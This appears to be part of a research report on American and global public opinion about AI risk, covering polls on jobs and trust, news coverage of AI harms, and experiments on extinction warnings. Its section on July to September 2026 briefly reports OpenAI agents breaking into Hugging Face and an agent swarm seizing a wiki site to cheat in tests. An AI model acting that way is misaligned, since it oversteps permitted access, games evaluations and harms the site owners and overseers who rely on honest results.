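Worry about jobs probably contributes to young people's pessimism about AI. In 2024, 64% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 71% said so, and only 5% expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30, and from 58% to 63% among those over 65.

In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% expected AI to reduce jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year before. Only 6% expected it to increase jobs, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac, which set no time limit, recorded the fastest rise in the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

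The three series that repeat their own questions all show an increase since 2025 or 2024, but these levels are not comparable across pollsters. Axios' *Americans are confused about AI* describes a November 2021 poll by the Stevens Institute of Technology and Morning Consult in which 71% of 2,200 adults believed that AI would reduce employment opportunities. Comparing that figure with Pew's 71% for 2026 would suggest that nothing had changed in five years.

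People who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also tend to worry about AI, though a person can expect this without much worry. CBS News found in September 2026 that people who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

### Bad for society, less bad for me

Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Asked about its effect on them personally, 49% said it was bad and 50% said it was good, The Pulse of NH reported. Strong views were mostly negative on both questions. For example, 15% thought AI was extremely bad for them personally, and 3% thought it was extremely good.

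Other surveys show the same gap. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. The gap is widest for work. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans said AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

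Some of this gap is reasonable. If AI eliminated one job in five, everybody could correctly predict fewer jobs, while four in five workers could correctly predict that they would keep theirs. AI could also damage elections or the courts, which would harm society without any particular voter feeling worse off.

A University of Wisconsin survey helps to separate reasonable judgement from wishful thinking because it also asked about the average American. The survey, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. Of the five possible answers, 48.6% chose one of the two highest risk levels for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average scores were about 3.5, 3.2 and 2.8 respectively.

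The drop from 3.5 for society to 3.2 for the average American needn't involve any mistake, since society can suffer in ways that the average person does not. The drop from 3.2 to 2.8 for respondents themselves is harder to defend. If a representative sample of Americans judged their personal risk accurately, their average score should be about the same as the score for the average American. More than half of the gap between society and self therefore seems to come from people thinking they are less at risk than others. Expected benefits barely differed, with 25.5% expecting AI to be highly beneficial for society and 25.3% expecting the same for themselves.

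This weakens the claim that gradual exposure helps society adapt, because a worker who expects AI to take other people's jobs may support retraining schemes in general and still not sign up for one.

### Party, sex and education

In 2025 Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI, after Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. That June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reprints part of Pew's analysis. Eom and colleagues found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saw a high risk to society that October.

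The 2026 polls mostly show a gap, with Democrats more worried:

- In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very concerned.
- In April, 61% of Democratic voters had an unfavourable view of AI, while 53% of Republican voters had a favourable one, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026).
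- In the autumn, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, appears in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
- In October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told ABC's pollsters that AI was bad for society.

The questions in these polls differ from those in 2025, so the polls alone can't prove that the parties moved apart. CBS News also found in September that views did not closely follow party or age. But the direction is the same in four polls by different organisations, and answers to the trust questions that Pew repeated, described below, show the parties separating between 2024 and 2026. Democrats have probably become the more worried party, though half of Republicans also worry about AI's speed.

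Women worry more about AI than men do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. Eom and colleagues found a smaller gap in perceived risk to society, with 51% for women and 45% for men.

More schooling appears to make people more hopeful about AI without making them less worried. In the Quinnipiac poll, 39% of people with a four-year degree were very concerned, compared with 38% of those without one, but 43% of graduates were at least somewhat excited, compared with 31% of non-graduates. The Wisconsin survey had the same pattern. Almost identical shares of graduates and people with no more than a high-school education saw a high risk to society, but 28% of graduates expected large benefits, compared with 21% of the high-school group.

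People who say they know more about AI are both more concerned and more excited about it. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, and they were also far more likely to be excited (44% compared with 12%). But 70% of those who said they knew hardly anything were still at least somewhat concerned, compared with 79% of those who said they knew a great deal, so people don't need to know much about AI to worry about it. Learning about AI may make people worry more strongly, or people may read about it because they already worry.

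### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). The median shares across countries were 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where around half were more concerned than excited, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

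Young Americans look unusual compared with young people in other countries. In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned. In Greece, for example, 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with only 18% of those under 35 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). In the United States, the age gap was already small in 2025 and had disappeared a year later. The figures for other countries are more than a year old, so young people there may also have become more concerned since then.

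Concern also differed by gender and education. In Britain, 47% of women were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of men, and in about half the countries people with less education were more concerned. Some of these differences may arise because, in several countries, older people, those with less education and those who were online less often were more likely to give no response.

Pew's question measures the balance between worry and excitement, so two equally worried countries can get very different scores if people in one are more excited. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, avoided this problem by measuring each emotion separately. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In advanced economies, 64% felt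 at least moderately worried about AI and 51% felt excited. In emerging economies, such as India, Nigeria and Brazil, 56% felt worried and 74% felt excited.

Worry differs by 8 points between richer and poorer countries, while excitement differs by 23. Hope also varies much more than fear across education levels in the United States. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may seem more useful where it fills a serious gap, such as a shortage of doctors.

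The study may exaggerate the contrast, because it was conducted online and half of all respondents had been to university. People in poorer countries who join online survey panels are likely to be better off than their neighbours, and high earners in this study trusted AI far more than low earners did. The differences between the two groups of countries remained after the researchers allowed for age and education, but the sample still excluded people who are offline. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Nigeria, Kenya and several other countries, so its results there are more representative.

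The Melbourne team had also surveyed 17 of its countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Across those countries, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62% by the end of 2024. It increased in 15 of the 17, including Brazil, where it went from 49% to 75%. The American jump in concern after 2022 was therefore part of a much wider rise, so American politics or news can't be the whole cause. Excitement rose only in South Korea, from 57% to 75%.

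### Trust in products, companies and governments

Pollsters ask separately about trust in AI products, in the companies that make or use them, and in governments, and it is easy to quote one figure as if it measured another.

In March 2026, 21% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 49% said only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. The share who trusted it most or almost all of the time had been 22% in Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), so it barely changed during a year in which many more people started using AI for research.

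Gillespie and colleagues define trust more strictly, as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. They asked whether people would rely on a system's output and share information with it, and across the 47 countries, 46% were willing to. More people agreed that AI systems were accurate and helpful (65%) than that they were safe, secure and ethically sound (52%). In the 17 countries with earlier data, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, with a larger drop in Japan, from 43% to 21%.

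The researchers think people became more realistic as they used AI more and saw its mistakes. That is plausible, but the surveys compare two separate samples two years apart, and much alarming news appeared in between.

**Companies.** Americans' trust is lower here, and lowest when polls ask about company leaders. In September 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% trusted them a lot. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Gallup asks about businesses in general, most of which buy AI from other companies. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

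Poor performance can't easily explain that fall in trust in businesses that use AI, because Americans' opinion of the technology was improving at the same time. In the same Gallup survey, the share who said AI was worse than people was lower than in 2023 by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for providing medical advice. Most of the shift was toward the view that AI was about as good as a person.

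**Governments.** In the February Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues show that this share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and many people's answers seem to have reflected their opinion of the president.

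Confidence in companies also diverged by party. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in them. By 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats did. Gallup's later survey suggests that Republicans have since become warier, as their trust in businesses fell from 41% to 35% in a year, but they remain the most trusting group.

Trust in government to regulate AI varies even more between countries. In Pew's 2025 international survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. Americans were split, with 44% trusting the United States to do it and 47% distrusting it. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that overall, 55% trusted their own country and 53% trusted the European Union. Only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, though most of the strongest AI systems come from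 those two countries. People in countries such as Kenya or Greece who worry about advanced AI mostly have to rely on companies and foreign governments that they did not elect and may not trust.

### Does trust change how people see the risks?

People who trust AI, or trust those who run it, also tend to accept it. In the 47-country study, the correlation between trust in AI systems and acceptance of them was 0.70 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Gillespie and colleagues then built a statistical model in which four factors could each influence trust and also affect acceptance directly. Each coefficient shows the strength of one link after accounting for the others.

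In the model, trust itself affects acceptance with a coefficient of 0.43. The total effect of any influence on acceptance is its direct effect plus the part that passes through trust:

total = direct effect + (effect on trust × 0.43)

| Influence | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in institutions and existing safeguards | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
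| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge and training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

On these numbers, someone who becomes more worried about AI's dangers would accept it only slightly less, while someone who loses confidence in companies and regulators would accept it much less. If that is right, rising concern alone will do little to make people resist AI.

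The model probably overstates the importance of institutions. Its measure of institutional confidence includes whether people believe that companies and governments will use AI in the public's interest. That is close to asking whether they trust AI, so a strong link between institutional confidence and trust in AI is partly built in. The survey also measured everything at one time, so the direction of each effect in the model is an untested assumption.

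*In AI We Trust* (2025), a study based on a nationally representative US survey, finds that people with more trust in the organisations responsible for AI support the technology more, partly because they see fewer risks and more benefits. The Melbourne model has the opposite order, with perceived risks lowering trust. Both effects may occur, and researchers can't separate them with a single survey. They could do so with an experiment that gives a random half of respondents a reason to distrust an AI company and then asks everyone about the technology's risks.

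The American study also found that the link between trust and support differed in strength or direction between liberals and conservatives. Along with Pew's partisan swap, this suggests that some Americans base their view of AI's risks on their view of whoever is in charge.

### When more trust is an improvement

Low trust is a problem only when the product, company or regulator deserves more trust than it gets. If a system is unreliable, people who trust it more will make more mistakes. Companies and governments still usually treat low trust as a problem to solve.

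For a product, the right amount of trust is something one can roughly calculate. It makes sense to use an answer without checking it only if:

error rate × cost of an error < cost of checking

Suppose checking a figure takes five minutes and fixing an unnoticed mistake takes two hours. An employee should then skip the check only if the system is wrong less than once in 24 answers. If a mistake would lose her a client, she should check even a much more accurate system. The 49% of Americans who trust AI information "only some of the time" may therefore be about right, and as people use AI for more serious work, they could have good reason to trust it less even as the systems improve.

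Many people are less careful with AI than their survey answers suggest. Two-thirds of employees in the 47-country study said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. About 74% of Americans in the Wisconsin survey agreed that an AI system could be wrong even when it gave a definitive answer, and 53% had received a wrong answer that sounded real. Raising these people's trust would not help them unless AI systems first made fewer errors.

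It is harder to say how much trust a company or a regulator deserves, because the public can't see most of what they do, and opinion polls can't settle the question. Between 2024 and 2026, trust in the US government to regulate AI fell sharply in one party and rose somewhat in the other, though both were judging the same government. Pew also found that people who view the EU, the United States or China favorably in general are more inclined to trust them on AI. India's 89% may reflect Indians' view of their country more than its AI rules.

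Distrust can also be useful. A public that believed AI companies were already acting responsibly would have less reason to demand inspections or safety rules, and gradual exposure is supposed to produce such demands. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lowering that number through advertising would not make society safer.

Trust is worth having when it rests on something that people outside the company can check. Gillespie and colleagues asked what would make respondents more willing to trust an AI system, and large majorities agreed with every measure listed. The right to keep one's own data out of the system had the most support, at 86%. A promise to train staff had 84%, while approval by an independent third party had the least support, at 74%, although a company would find it harder to fake.

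## What news coverage of AI risk contains and how it reaches opinion

Most people have never seen an AI system do something dangerous, so they learn about the risks of advanced AI mainly from news, films and other people. Whether gradual exposure helps society adapt therefore depends heavily on what journalists cover and how audiences respond.

### Three routes from coverage to opinion

Coverage can change which issues people consider important, an effect communication researchers call agenda-setting. The classic evidence is Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's 1972 paper *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They compared the answers with how much attention the news media serving the town gave each issue, and found a correlation of 0.97. After two weeks of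 headlines about rogue AI agents, a voter might start to consider AI when choosing a candidate, while still being undecided about whether the danger is real.

Coverage can also affect how people think about an issue by making some aspects of it stand out, which is called framing. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes two common frames for new technologies. The "social progress" frame presents a technology as a solution to problems, as when CBS News reported in April 2020 on doctors and "hi-tech wizards" using AI against the coronavirus. The "Pandora's box" frame presents it as something that could get out of control, as when a New York Times piece that June raised the prospect of a malevolent AI running amok. A frame doesn't always imply a position. For example, journalists can use a public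 accountability frame to argue for funding AI research or for banning government use of facial recognition.

The third route is the social amplification of risk, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues described in a 1988 paper of that name. An accident or a warning sends out a signal, which scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners, friends and anyone else who passes it on can strengthen or weaken. Their reactions then have further effects, such as lost sales, new rules or lasting distrust. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, one of his posts drew more than 172 million views, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. President Trump called such warnings "a hoax", which probably weakened the signal for many of his supporters.

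Kasperson's framework is more useful for describing such episodes afterwards than for predicting which signals will grow. The word "amplification" also suggests that a risk has a known size which the public reaction can exceed, but experts disagree about the size of the existential risk from AI.

The psychologist Paul Slovic's research suggests which signals are likely to grow. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on various qualities, most of which reduced to two dimensions. People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and they find it unfamiliar when it seems new, invisible and poorly understood. Dread and unfamiliarity both tend to raise perceived risk, though dread matters more. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies,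 while experts ranked it 20th.

Slovic also noticed that a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause more public alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people understand trains but take the reactor accident as a sign of worse to come. Extinction from AI is dreadful and unfamiliar, so an AI accident that injures nobody could still alarm people. But everyday use makes AI more familiar, which, given Slovic's findings, could lower perceived risk even while the systems become more dangerous.

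### What the coverage contains

Two studies by the same team measured which risks journalists write about. For the first, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from 115 news sites in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that described harms and to sort each harm into one of seven categories. The model agreed well with the researchers' own labels on a test sample. It found harms in 12,385 articles. These are the percentages of articles in each country that covered the four categories with the fullest published figures:

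| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

The countries differed more in how they ranked the risks by coverage than in which risks they covered. Job losses and inequality got the most coverage in South Africa and the United States, and deliberate misuse got the most in the other four. Reliance on AI and loss of independence was the least covered category everywhere, at 9.3% overall. Yet most Americans in ABC's October 2026 poll saw a high risk of losing independence. Either coverage has changed a lot since 2024 or people can come to worry about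 a risk like this without much help from the news.

The researchers also compared 7,893 articles from American outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets, and discrimination in 36.1%, compared with 24.9%. But the two sides had different concerns. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots that favoured the left and about Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected Black and other minority applicants and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Readers on each side could therefore become more worried about biased AI but want opposite remedies.

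Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets, compared with 36.7% from left-wing outlets and 40.2% from centre-right outlets. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few busy websites could strongly affect the right-wing figure.

### How much coverage concerns extinction

A second study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, applied the same method to English-language news from 27 countries over the same period. Of 16,312 articles that described harms from AI, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as job losses and election deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms and violations of rights. Existential risks, which included both extinction and loss of control over AI systems leading to war, appeared in 7.24%.

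The percentage is a share of articles about harm, and many AI articles don't mention harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the team collected. Someone who read one AI story a day would have come across existential risk about once a month.

GPT-4o was less accurate in this study, which used more categories. The researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and kept only the broad categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases. If the model missed 30% of the articles about existential risk and wrongly flagged none, the true share would be about 10% of articles about harm. It did wrongly flag some, so the true share is probably lower. The researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had links to, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably underrepresented.

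Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues noticed a similar difference in American coverage of AI safety. Right-wing outlets wrote about AI destroying humanity or escaping human control, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable systems with weak safeguards. Republicans were also more worried than Democrats then, though that has probably reversed since. Both samples end in 2024, so they can't show whether the outlets' coverage changed in the same way.

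### Caution about hype is a different thing from caution about risk

*Disappointment or hype* (2026), by a team under the sociologist Lilla Vicsek, tested the common complaint that journalists exaggerate what AI can do. It found that most articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year before the breakthrough of generative AI were restrained and often sceptical. The articles rarely mentioned mass unemployment or superintelligence. When they did, journalists usually presented these prospects as unrealistic or exaggerated, according to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026).

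Such coverage may limit hype, but it is less useful as a warning. Vicsek points out that generative AI was technically mature well before 2022, yet the press paid it fairly little attention. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, a careful reader of these newspapers would have learned that AI was disappointing. Gradual exposure can prepare people only if somebody tells them about a capability while it is still new, and a journalist who has seen many exaggerated claims has good reason to ignore the next one.

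Articles were noticeably more positive when the only person they quoted was a company representative talking about the company's own product. By September 2026, some of the most alarming claims in the news came from AI companies' staff and chief executives, so stories with a company source are no longer reliably positive.

Brewer and colleagues found the social progress frame in 55% of coverage in 2020 and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. This finding is compatible with the other study's, although they appear to conflict, because the studies measured different things in different years. A story about software that helps radiologists a little would count as social progress in one study and as restrained in the other.

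### News, science fiction and changes in attitude

Brewer and colleagues also had the research centre NORC survey 1,936 American adults in March 2020. NORC asked them what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13% mentioned a Pandora's box danger, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% mentioned social progress. Only 56 people, about 3% of the sample, thought first of AI taking over or ending the world.

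People's answers mentioned danger more often than progress, although progress was more common in the news coverage. But people who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention either frame. People who watched science fiction were more likely to mention films, of which *The Terminator* was the most popular, but they were not clearly more or less likely to mention danger or progress.

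People who followed technology news also supported AI more, but this correlation doesn't establish why. News may have made readers more favourable to AI, or people who already liked technology may have chosen to read about it. Something else, such as working with software engineers, could also cause both.

NORC questioned 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Among people with the same attitude in March, those who followed technology news nearly every day were about 0.3 points more favourable by then, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who rarely did. Science fiction viewing by itself predicted no change. It was associated with rising support among people who also followed technology news closely, and with falling support among people who often talked about technology, but these combined effects explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

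The second interview helps because attitudes in September can't have caused news habits in March, but it doesn't prove that the news habits caused the attitudes. Three survey questions measure an attitude only roughly, so two people with the same score in March may have had slightly different attitudes. The one who reads technology news every day is probably a little keener on AI than her score suggests, and she will tend to score higher than the other in September even if she hasn't changed her mind. An interest in technology could also make someone both read the news and warm to AI over time. Randomized experiments avoid these problems, but they usually show people a single message once, which is not much like months of news.

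### The events of July to September 2026

Large news events offer another kind of evidence. If a sudden burst of coverage reaches nearly everybody, pollsters can compare opinion before and after it, in what researchers call a natural experiment. The warnings of September 2026 come close to one, although they followed other alarming news:

- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. It published a technical report on 26 August, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*.
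- On the weekend of 5 September Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a German wiki site and used it to cheat in tests, as LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* recounts.
- On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.
- On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him.

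Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did. But this time, important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed, which was new according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned (*Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, International Business Times). Coxon's warning was also harder to dismiss as advertising than a chief executive's, since he had given up his job.

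Some people dismissed the warnings anyway. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by them but thought some of the messaging could be marketing, as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The magazine National Review suspected Amodei and Altman of wanting regulation that would protect their lead. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* points out that companies had met this suspicion for years.

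### Opinion before and after

In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans had followed the news. Yet The Straits Times reported that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August.

A rise of three points could easily be chance. If the August poll had 1,277 respondents, as September's did, the margin of error on the change is:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

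The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. A larger August sample would narrow this range, but the margin would still be 2.7 points even if that poll had measured opinion perfectly. Changes of this size also occur without such dramatic news. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March, 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade. In its June and July survey, 39% did.

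The result rules out a very large effect. A rise of seven points would mean that, on balance, about one in ten people who followed the news had moved to a negative view, and the rise was probably smaller.

The share of people who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also barely moved, from 55% in March to 53% in late September. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of 3.3 points, according to eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). If September's margin was similar, the margin on the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points, so the true change was between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three. By the same calculation, the 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 is far too large to be chance, and it happened before any of the events listed above.

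Neither question is about extinction, but Reuters and Ipsos asked about that between 30 September and 5 October. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, 61% of adults said that AI could threaten humanity's future. The wording and the groups surveyed differ, but the answers changed remarkably little over three years in which AI systems improved so much.

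Voters did change their minds on the more specific question of whether the government should use AI to choose military targets. In the same October poll, 57% said it should not, up from 49% in August 2025, according to *對AI疑慮升高*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The October sample included 3,526 registered voters, so the eight-point rise is much larger than chance would explain unless the earlier sample was very small. The extinction question may have missed a similar change, because someone who already thought in 2025 that AI "could" endanger humanity would give the same answer in 2026, even if they now thought the danger ten times as likely.

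### What these polls could have missed

The polls taken before and after the September warnings are weak tests of the warnings' effect on opinion, partly because they didn't cover the same subject. Coxon and Amodei warned about systems that companies might build within the next few years. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI is having a negative effect now, and Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives. A teacher who finds AI useful for planning lessons could believe the warnings and still tell Quinnipiac that AI will do her more good than harm.

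The August reading also came after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If that news had already made people more negative, comparing August with September would not capture that change. Quinnipiac's March poll is a better baseline, but other news in the six months between it and the September poll could also have affected opinion.

Half of the respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. Reuters described them as unsure or not answering, but Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reported that a majority of Americans considered AI's effect on society mixed. People in this middle group can become much more worried without changing their answer. So can people who already answered negatively, because the question didn't measure how strongly they felt.

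National averages may also hide changes in opposite directions. If the warnings alarmed some Democrats while Trump's "hoax" remark reassured some Republicans, the average could stay the same. Results by party for the same question in August and September would show whether this happened.

If news coverage affected opinion in September, it most likely did so through agenda-setting, which neither comparison tested. A direct test would measure whether more people named AI as an important issue. Only 6% of voters polled in early summer put it among their top two issues, and pollsters could have repeated that question in October. A panel survey would be better because it could separate people who followed the news from those who didn't. The 31% who didn't follow it would still be an imperfect comparison group, since people who ignore such a big story probably differ in other ways.

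## Experiments that show people messages about AI risk

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, which the September polls could not. But the experiments cover a narrower situation, in which someone reads an assigned text and answers questions about it a few minutes later.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

The much-debated distraction argument is that talk of AI ending humanity draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The journal *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about risk assessment, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

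The main test of this idea comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five news headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

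Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass an ordinary significance test by chance even if all were false.

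| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was only slightly more capable of causing catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28, which is 7% of the scale's range.

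If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points for the third study on that question, so the true effect there could range from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. This rules out a large distraction effect, at least for these headlines and in the minutes after people read them.

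The scores in the second study might have fallen because of comparison rather than distraction. Someone who has just read about extinction may give a biased hiring tool a lower score for impact because it looks small next to extinction, while caring about it as much as before.

Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents this as the main finding. But participants rated capability, likelihood and impact, not how worried they were. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that the ratings show only that people think existential harm is less likely, a view that is hard to dispute when some immediate harms are already happening.

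It is also odd that participants, on average, rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, since existential harms include the end of humanity and immediate harms include biased software. Perhaps they gave anything serious a high score. A ten-point scale leaves little room to show that one outcome is thousands of times worse than another.

One reader of the blog post objected that even if talk of extinction doesn't reduce concern about bias, talk of bias could still reduce concern about extinction. The experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms, so the same data could help answer this, but the published article concentrates on the extinction headlines.

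### Distraction through money and politics

People who accept these results can still defend the distraction argument by applying it to institutions instead of individuals, a version that survey experiments can't test. Although a voter can worry about two problems without worrying less about either, a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget, so time and money spent on one problem may leave less for another.

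Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the institutional version in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation;
- companies steer public debate towards future risks;
- politicians write laws about future systems.

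The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

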